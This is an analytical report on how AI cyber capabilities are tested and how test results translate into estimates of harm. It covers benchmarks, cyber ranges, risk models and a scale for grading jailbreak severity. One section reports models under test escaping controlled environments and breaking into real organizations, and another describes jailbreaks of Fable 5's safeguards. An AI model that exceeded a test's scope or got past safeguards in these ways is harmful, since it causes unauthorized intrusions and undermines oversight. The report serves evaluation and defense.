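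In most tests of exploit development, the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to exploit it, without having to find the flaw itself. The table, which draws on Epoch AI's review, shows how much the definition of success varies between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 past software vulnerabilities | A description of the flaw | A crash that doesn't also happen in the patched program |
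| CVE-Bench | 40 web applications with known flaws | Access to the application; in OpenAI's version, no description of the flaw | Any one of eight harmful outcomes, such as reading protected files |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code | A description of the flaw, with standard protections on | Partial credit for up to 16 milestones |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs | A description of the flaw, with standard protections off | Arbitrary code execution, with no partial credit |
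| SCONE-Bench | 405 smart contracts (programs that hold or move cryptocurrency) | The contract's code | Exploiting the contract in simulation |

The top milestone on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make the target run any code they choose. Causing a crash is a much weaker result. It shows that the model can trigger the flaw, but an attacker usually wants to control a program rather than just stop it.

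UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), scored 24%. K3 earned its score without finishing any exploits. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on 20 of them on average. For assessing operability, the code execution result matters more than the overall score.

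Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI has no doubt that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploit development. According to Epoch AI, some skeptics thought the two models were about equal because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was at a similar level, while others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

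A real attack would take more than a finished exploit from one of these tests. Exploits for the V8 flaws work inside the browser's sandbox, a barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer, so an attacker would generally need a second flaw to get out. The tests also don't include a network to cross or anything to steal.

### Whole attacks on a cyber range

Before any model could finish a whole attack, testers had to decide which parts to measure. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers condensed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks into seven typical attack chains. They then looked for the stages where effort or expertise holds attackers back, since AI might help most there, and wrote 50 challenges for different stages. They judged that the models of the time were unlikely to give attackers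 breakthrough abilities by themselves. That judgment is out of date, but their criticism that existing tests neglected evasion and persistence (keeping access after getting in) also applies to Zero Energy, which measured neither.

Testers use a cyber range to check whether a model can link the stages of an attack. UK AISI's 32-step corporate range, called The Last Ones, contains about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely. Testers record how often the model finishes and how many steps it completes on average.

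In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the following month, reported six successes in 10 for a newer version of the same model and three in 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version was also the first model to complete the institute's industrial range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of 10 attempts. With only 10 attempts each, two models that both had a 45% chance of finishing could easily differ by this much, with one succeeding six times and the other three.

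Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts and completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. UK AISI and CAISI take the one success as evidence that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own when directed to and given initial access. The evidence supports this modest claim. The Last Ones was built with a route to the goal, and it has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms.

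For the second half of its index, Booz Allen gives a model control of an attacker's machine and scores how far it gets through seven stages, from gathering information to gaining administrative control of a company-style network. Each model attempts the attack both with and without stolen login credentials. Scorers use the network's logs and sensors as well as the model's account of its actions. In the first ranking, Claude Mythos scored 74 for vulnerability research and 86 for the attack, for an index of 80. Grok-4.5 came second with 49. Four of the 18 models reached the final stage, but only Mythos did so without credentials.

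The index averages the research and attack scores, so it can hide differences in operability. Muse Spark 1.1, a US model, and Kimi K3 both have an index of 38. Muse Spark scored 20 for research and 56 for the attack, and it reached the final stage. K3 scored 38 on both and got only as far as moving between machines. The attack score is therefore more informative about operability than the index.

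By October the index covered 30 models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, gaining full administrative control in every attempt, both with and without credentials. Booz Allen notes that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks where its testers lacked special authorization from the developer. The index therefore partly measures safeguards, and a low attack score may reflect refusals rather than inability. UK AISI and CAISI avoided this problem with US models by testing them with system-level safeguards disabled. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells cyber services to the US government and argues in the same report for faster investment in AI for offense and defense.

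Irregular designed *CyScenarioBench* to add some of what these ranges lack. Its scenarios are based on real incidents and include simulated employees who can become suspicious and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training, and concedes that no simulation fully reproduces real defenses and human behavior. Scores are much lower than on puzzles. According to Epoch AI's review, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs in full and Mythos Preview 29.2%, even though Mythos Preview had solved 73% of UK AISI's expert puzzles. As expected, the gap suggests that chaining steps together is harder, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so it isn't a precise measure of how much harder.

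Irregular also reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra than UK AISI did. It found that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, because a network can follow good security practice, as Zero Energy did, and still be easier to attack than Irregular's toughest targets.

### Tools, budget, attempts and starting access

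A test score depends on both the model and its setup, and changing the setup can matter as much as changing the model. The setup includes the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that connects a model to tools, memory and feedback from its actions. In Booz Allen's standard test, models issue commands without a harness, and Claude Sonnet 5 got no further than initial access. When Booz Allen's testers paired a Claude Sonnet model with an attack harness, it rivaled Claude Mythos. Ranking models without harnesses could therefore badly understate what an attacker could do with a cheaper model and some engineering.

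Testers also limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model can read and write. UK AISI caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. GPT-5.5 failed to reliably solve one of the six longest tasks under the cap, but solved it every time without the cap. The Last Ones has a limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. An attacker with more money could pay for more tokens than testers allow, so a failure under a fixed token limit is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

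A model's score can depend heavily on how many tries it gets. Many benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single try, which researchers call pass@1. Others count a task as solved if any of several tries succeeds, as OpenAI does with 16 tries on its internal cyber ranges. A model with a 10% chance per try, roughly what Kimi K3 showed on The Last Ones, would succeed at least once in 16 independent tries about 81% of the time. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether the attacker can keep trying after a failure. An attacker scanning thousands of poorly defended companies can fail at nearly all of them and move on, but one targeting a single well-guarded company may get only one chance, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

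Starting access matters because breaking in can be a large part of an attack. The Last Ones begins with the attacker already on the network, and Zero Energy effectively did too because of the setup error. Booz Allen's comparison with and without stolen credentials separates models that can only exploit existing access from those that can also gain it. A model that needs stolen credentials is still dangerous, because criminals can get them in other ways.

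### Why old tests stopped separating models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer rank them. This can happen below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of the software flaws it includes allow arbitrary code execution, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score.

To measure progress in time, UK AISI estimated how long human experts would need for each of its narrow tasks, then calculated the length of task that a model could complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Soon afterwards Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks estimated to take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt, even with the token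 cap. The longest task in the set was estimated at 12 hours, so the institute had no harder tasks to find the model's limit.

Old material also becomes unreliable once models may have seen it in training, as OpenAI suspected when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. *GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, reports that the model scored 39.0% on the rebuilt version, which uses flaws from the previous three months. Part of that drop may be because the new flaws are harder, not because the model had memorized the old ones. The same source reports a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym. If that is a share of all 898 tasks, it amounts to about two-thirds of those that are probably solvable.

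Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin. He said his company had decided by late 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "useless", after its agents beat all of them within four weeks. Armadin sells an alternative, but scores published since then mostly support his claim about the older benchmarks. He wants tests that involve longer attacks and record how much effort or money each attack takes.

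Zero Energy shows why the second part of that proposal is useful. The institute had expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time anyone used it. Both have a 100% success rate, so only time and cost distinguish them, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed well under half as much of each. Cost is also closer to what an attacker cares about. A model that can break into a network for $10,000 and one that can do it for $168 may get the same score, but far more people could afford to use the second one repeatedly.

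### When tests reached real systems

Realistic tests have also caused real intrusions. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) covers OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models under test had escaped a controlled environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations, and the company later found a fourth. In the first three, Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because the environment at Irregular was misconfigured. After a similar mistake, an OpenAI model got into a real website during tests at Irregular. UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet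 access so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's models used only basic techniques, so its cases are better evidence of poor containment than of advanced ability. Anthropic concluded that testers should check every route to the internet before a test, monitor runs as they happen, and tell the model exactly which systems it may attack. Full isolation is safer but makes a test less like a real attack. The models in Zero Energy, for example, had no internet access, which almost any human intruder would have.

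## How test results are turned into an estimate of harm

GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy shows what the model can do to that network, but not how many more serious attacks will happen because the model exists. That depends on how many people want to attack, whether they would switch from the tools they already have, how quickly defenders respond, and how much damage a successful attack does. It also depends on which step of an attack the model helps with. A small gain in ability that removes the only obstacle stopping attackers might cause much more harm than a large gain on a step they already find easy.

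Assessors need a risk model to turn a test score into an estimate of harm. A risk model is a structured account of how a capability could lead to harm and how likely or large that harm might be. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) found few published risk models for cyber. They point out that without one, it is hard to tell whether a weak test result means an AI model is safe or a strong one means it is too dangerous.

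### Why a benchmark score is not a measure of risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers often present success on a cyber benchmark as direct evidence of risk when it isn't. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A risk assessment has to identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur, and estimate the consequences.
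2. A benchmark identifies a hazard and measures how reliably a model can do the task. That is only part of estimating frequency, and it leaves out consequences entirely.
3. Frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the ability. They are more likely to if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, takes little skill, and evades defenses at least as well as their current methods.
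4. Consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before.
5. Researchers have a poor record of guessing which abilities attackers will adopt.
6. So a benchmark score can't establish how much risk a model poses.

The paper's evidence for the poor record includes phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or get into systems. Language models write fluent emails easily, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. One possible reason is that writing the email was never the difficult part. The paper also cites Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails obvious on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. If he is right, studies of how convincing AI emails are have measured the wrong thing.

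In their own worked example, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chat assistant, worded neutrally to hide their purpose. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered at least 90% of them, though they refused most of the openly malicious requests in an older benchmark. Claude and GPT-4 were right a little over half the time, and Gemini a third of the time. The researchers rated the risk as only moderate. They judged that this kind of help sped up known techniques without greatly reducing costs, and that a complete novice still couldn't carry out a whole attack with it.

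The steps about what a benchmark measures don't depend on how good the models are, so results from stronger models can't refute them. But the models of 2026 have weakened the judgments that kept the rating moderate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 and involved no human help, so it is hard to argue that the savings are modest. The paper also said that AI agents often took custom software and "immense skill" to build, but in Booz Allen's standard test Claude Mythos reached the final stage without a harness. The evidence on novelty is more mixed. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes Mythos finding and exploiting zero-day flaws in every major operating system and web browser, which is new for an AI model but not a new kind of attack.

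The condition about evading defenses has held up better. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on evasion than on Irregular's other challenges, and nobody was monitoring the Zero Energy network. An attacker who must avoid being caught may still have reason to hesitate.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threatening, so testers should track many of them as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. This is fair, but less than two years separate their moderate rating from the Zero Energy results, and someone who had used the rating to decide what to test would have had to revise it quickly.

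### A scenario model: AI-enabled worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Halstead and Righetti, at the research group GovAI, modeled worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions of these attacks could have caused around $100 billion.

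They chose worms partly because a scarcity of "elite exploits" seems to hold attackers back. An elite exploit needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker a high degree of control, and works on more than 10 million systems. They point out that both 2017 worms appeared within two months of the leak that supplied their exploits. A test of exploit development therefore bears more directly on harm from worms than on harm from, say, espionage, which takes a much wider range of skills.

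The model sorts attackers into five classes, from about a million hobbyists to about five leading states. For each class it multiplies capability, the probability that an attacker in the class could launch such a worm within a year, by willingness, the probability that at least one of them would want to. This gives the class's probability of attacking, p. The classes are then combined:

Chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

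Expected damage = chance of at least one attack × damage from an attack

In the report's illustration, a 20% chance of an attack that would cost $10 billion gives an expected damage of $2 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti estimate what AI adds by taking the difference between expected damage with and without a hypothetical advance. In their hypothetical, a study finds that 25% of moderately skilled hackers can develop elite exploits after three months of full-time work with a frontier model. By default, they assume that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards.

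The researchers based the model's probabilities on their own estimates and on a survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). With the advance, expected damage from the first major worm rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. They also asked respondents to estimate the overall risk directly, without the model. The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

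These are very rough figures. Only 21 people answered the first wave of the survey and 17 the second, and four of those 17 were cybersecurity experts. The researchers recruited the experts largely for their availability, and respondents disagreed a lot about how willing states are to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are. The calculation of added damage also leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders, who could use the same model to find and fix flaws first.

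The formula treats the classes as independent, but a single leak in 2017 equipped more than one attacker. If a new exploit spread in the same way, the formula would overstate the chance of at least one attack and leave out the chance of several. It also assumes that everyone in a class is equally capable, which is hard to reconcile with an advance that helps a quarter of them. If ten hackers were willing to release a worm and each had a separate 25% chance of being able to build the exploit, the chance that at least one could would be about 94%. If instead there were a 25% chance that all ten could and a 75% chance that none could, it would be 25%. Halstead and Righetti say that in retrospect they might have included the number of attackers as a separate parameter.

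The model's main advantage is that it specifies which test result would matter. No public test of the Astra models or Mythos comes close to that study, because the tests measured what an AI model does alone, not what moderately skilled people achieve with it over three months. The median expert expected the advance in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts predate Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts look conservative. They don't consider the threshold met, because when they wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it. Kimi K3 didn't finish any exploit on ExploitBench, which suggests that the open-weight models of summer 2026 were still some way short of the threshold.

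The estimates leave out worms that adapt after release. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* describes a prototype that researchers built in an isolated virtual environment. The prototype shows that the omission matters, but not how much harm such a worm would do on real networks.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of the things that affect a risk. Each node is a variable, with a probability for each state it could be in, and arrows show which variables influence which others. When new evidence changes one node, the network updates the rest. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such networks for AI cyber risk. One sample node is the quality of the malicious code a model produces, and the network would include the probability that this quality is "expert-level".

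The researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, would take the probabilities from incident records, academic studies, model tests and expert judgment. Where data are scarce, experts would supply estimates and say how confident they are. The network would give a more confident estimate more weight, as if it came from a larger sample, and real data could gradually outweigh it. A benchmark score would be one of several inputs, so it would not be treated as the risk itself.

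The paper uses phishing as its example. The diagram includes the AI's command of language and the company's email filtering, and ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. The paper gives no probabilities for these nodes, but it cites measurements that could inform them. In one experiment, people clicked on 54% of phishing messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% of ordinary ones. The paper also cites a 97.25% detection rate for phishing.

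With those numbers, 1,000 delivered emails would produce about 120 clicks if they were ordinary phishing and 540 if AI had written them. The AI's uplift is therefore 4.5-fold for a criminal who sends ordinary phishing and roughly zero for an expert, apart from the time saved. If a filter first caught 97.25% of the AI's emails, about 28 would get through and about 15 people would click. The same filter would reduce clicks on ordinary phishing to about three. In this sketch the filter changes the number of clicks far more than the AI does, and an assessment of the model alone would leave out the filter's effect.

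A real network would need more than this multiplication. The sketch assumes that a filter performs as well in a company's inbox as in a study, and that the emails that get past it are as convincing to people as the rest. Dropping the second assumption would require estimating how filtering and clicking both vary with the quality of the AI's writing. The measurements also don't quite fit the diagram, because clicking on a link isn't the same as opening an email.

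Jackson and colleagues conclude that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities. Their phishing case shows that researchers can plausibly map the risk and find some relevant data, but it doesn't produce an estimate of harm.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) builds networks for nine kinds of attack. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by their research group SaferAI, explains the method. Expected annual harm is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes, the probability of success, and the damage per success. To link this formula to test results, the researchers asked experts how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given step of an attack with help from a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Nine experts answered in two rounds, with a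 discussion in between. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies.

Estimated damage in that scenario rose with AI capability, and so did the uncertainty. The damage estimate was more sensitive to scores on BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities, than to scores on the puzzles in Cybench. The most useful result may be that AI changed which step was harder for attackers. Without AI, they had more trouble gaining extra permissions than moving between machines, but with the AI of late 2025, they had more trouble moving between machines. This could help defenders decide what to protect, even if the dollar figures are wrong. SaferAI assumes in its models that defenses stay the same as AI improves, and it hasn't yet checked the models against real incidents.

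A commenter on the post questioned whether this detail improves the final estimate. He suggested asking experts to estimate annual damage directly, arguing that a chain of multiplied steps leaves out large effects, such as a surge in attacks once they become profitable. SaferAI replied that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where experts disagree, but conceded that it hadn't compared the two approaches. Halstead and Righetti used both and got answers of the same order of magnitude. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the people who gave the direct estimates had all read the same background report.

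### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

A developer can avoid estimating harm if it can show that its model lacks the capabilities that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk. In 2024, researchers at the UK institute published a template for making this argument, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. To use the template, a developer describes ways the model could cause harm, chooses proxy tasks for the abilities each would require, specifies how to test the model on them, and reports the results.

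Estimating harm from test results works well when the model fails. If a well-equipped model can't do a proxy task that is easier than the real attack, it probably can't do the attack either, and the estimate doesn't require knowing how many criminals would try. This conclusion can still be wrong if testers overlook a route to harm or give the model worse tools than an attacker would build.

If a model passes the proxy test, a developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model is incapable of the real attack. Passing doesn't prove that the model is capable of it either, because the real attack may be much harder than the proxy. OpenAI can't argue inability for GPT-6.2 Astra when it rates the model's cyber capability as Critical. The template was therefore suited to a time when the best models failed most hard tests, though it may still suit weaker models. OpenAI now uses safety cases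 in its own reviews, but for the strongest models these have to depend on safeguards, limited access or the state of defenses. A developer then has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, which requires some estimate of harm.

### What real attacks add

If AI is already increasing harm, some of the increase should show up in records of attacks. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, published in November, gives figures from the security firm VulnCheck. By the middle of that month, the number of software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

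If the share of flaws exploited was about 1.4% in both years, the number exploited at least doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 out of 100,000. Attackers may therefore have benefited even though the share held steady. The figures don't show whether attackers used AI to exploit the flaws or how much damage followed. They also leave out any exploitation that nobody noticed, and attackers may yet use flaws recorded late in the year. One flaw in very common software, like the one behind WannaCry, can matter more than hundreds of others.

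Individual cases show more directly what attackers do with AI. Jackson and colleagues recount two that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. The first case is evidence that AI can enable less skilled people to carry out attacks. Both cases involved models weaker than those of late 2026.

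These cases show that attackers use AI, but not how often. Anthropic sees misuse of its own models but sees little of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Measuring uplift also requires a comparison with what the same attackers would have achieved without AI, which no one can observe. The criminal might have hired help or chosen easier targets, and the Chinese group might have used more staff.

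Larger statistics have the same problem. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted 311% more phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2020. But almost half of that period came before ChatGPT's release, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that the group's counts fell suddenly in 2023 after a provider of free web domains shut down. Attack counts also don't measure harm. The FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2024, more than about any other crime, but reported losses were a little over $70 million, or roughly $360 per complaint. That total may leave out later losses from break-ins that began with a phishing email.

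The record is least informative about rare disasters, which are the main focus of the worm model and of most developers' thresholds. Even with a 20% chance of a major worm each year, as in Halstead and Righetti's illustration, four years out of five would pass without one. A few years without a major worm would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI had raised the risk.

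## How testers decide that a jailbreak is significant

Halstead and Righetti's estimate of the harm from worms assumed an AI model without safeguards. Most people can use the leading models only with safeguards on, so the harm these models add depends partly on how well the safeguards work. Someone usually finds a way past them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find a successful prompt, or how much the attacker could do with it. Testers look mainly at these two things when they decide whether a jailbreak is significant.

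### What the safeguards should block

A jailbreak matters only if it gives users access to something that should be blocked, so testers first need to know what the safeguards are meant to block. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available again in July 2026, it published the four categories of cyber use that it trains the model's safety classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | What it covers | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
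|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Work that helps attackers far more than defenders | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Work that security professionals do every day but that imitates an attack | Authorized break-ins, writing exploits, finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
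| Low-risk dual use | Work that tends toward defense | Scanning public systems, finding software vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Ordinary defensive and IT work with little chance of abuse | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow it |

The line between the top two categories is partly a judgment call. Anthropic accepts that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. It prohibits them anyway because they can do so much harm and are so common in real attacks.

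For requests to find flaws, the line between high and low risk depends on uplift. The same request can therefore move from high to low risk once another company releases a model that can do the same work.

Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover theft from cryptocurrency wallets, or fraud and scams that involve no malware, though the company has separate classifiers for some of the topics they leave out. A jailbreak that helped someone run scams on a huge scale would be relevant to Meta's Cyber 3 threshold, but it wouldn't count as a cyber jailbreak under Anthropic's scheme. Nor would a prompt that gets Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives it and publishes itself.

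Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. They therefore block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls the "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

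Even a good classifier mostly blocks defenders, because most people who ask an AI model for security help are defenders, as *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) points out. Suppose that one cyber request in 100 is harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and 990 harmless ones. The Resilient Cyber article reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks, the classifier switched him to the older model.

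The developer can change the margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* describes an update after which the biology classifier blocks far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The margin also affects how much a jailbreak matters. When the margin is wide, a user can get past the classifiers and obtain only an answer that the developer blocked as a precaution. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. In a narrow harmful jailbreak, the user reaches one specific dangerous behavior, and Anthropic typically rates these jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviors.

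Universal jailbreaks are more worrying than narrow ones for cyberattacks because an attack can involve many steps. A universal jailbreak could help an attacker with nearly all of the 32 steps in UK AISI's simulated corporate attack. A narrow jailbreak might help with one or two, and the attacker would have to find another jailbreak, or another source of help, for most of the rest.

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor. The company made this judgment itself, shortly after a dispute over one of those jailbreaks had led the US government to restrict the model. The judgment also depends on where Anthropic sets the edge of its margin. If the company had put flaw-finding in the wrong category, it would also be wrong about which jailbreaks are minor.

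People also define "jailbreak" differently. In June an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. That definition excludes minor bypasses. The spokesperson was responding to a researcher who had gotten past Fable 5's conversational refusals, and the company's point was that the separate classifiers, which guard against the worst risks, were still working. That is a fair point about severity, but the terminology is clearer if "jailbreak" covers every bypass and a separate grade shows how bad each one is.

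"Universal" is also used inconsistently. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) applies the word to a jailbreak that works across many different requests, potentially in unrelated areas such as hacking and biological weapons. Anthropic applies it to one that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards and none had found a universal jailbreak. But CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation for the model, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

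The two accounts are compatible if UK AISI's jailbreak unblocked only a limited range of tasks. But a jailbreak that isn't universal can still be useful to an attacker, especially if it keeps working while the model runs commands and reacts to the results.

Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak. For Fable 5, it aimed to keep non-universal jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to produce, and catch successful attacks through monitoring. To support the monitoring, it requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

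### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and its partners in Project Glasswing, who include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have drafted a scale for grading cyber jailbreaks called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each were three times as serious, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1.

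An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- *Breadth of capability gain* is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores 0.
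- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

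The first and third axes, capability gain and ease of weaponization, are easy to confuse because both involve expertise. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, so a jailbreak that only helps novices scores lower than one that helps experts. Ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that takes great skill at prompting but yields expert-level exploits would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

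Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports 20 software vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which one is real, the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview improved on earlier models partly by raising fewer false alarms, so the same jailbreak technique might deserve a higher score on a newer model.

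If capability gain is zero, testers stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. This rule applies to most minor jailbreaks. For example, the safety margin includes requests to find software vulnerabilities that other tools already find, and unblocking one of those requests gives an attacker no new capability.

Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. Anthropic describes its scale as logarithmic in spirit, and adding scores on a logarithmic scale corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. The method therefore resembles SaferAI's formula for expected harm, which also multiplies its inputs. The resemblance is loose because nobody has measured the axes in real units, so a point for discoverability may not represent the same amount of harm as a point for capability gain.

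*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is rated CJS-0 because it comes from widely available tutorials. Few people would dispute either grade, but jailbreaks that score high on some axes and low on others are harder to grade.

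Anthropic deals with some of these by letting assessors raise the provisional level. It lists three possible grounds, and allows for others:

- The jailbreak has produced a particular output that is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a critical, hard-to-find software vulnerability in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick fix, because the jailbreak exploits something fundamental about the model.
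- The jailbreak combines with other unresolved findings into something materially worse.
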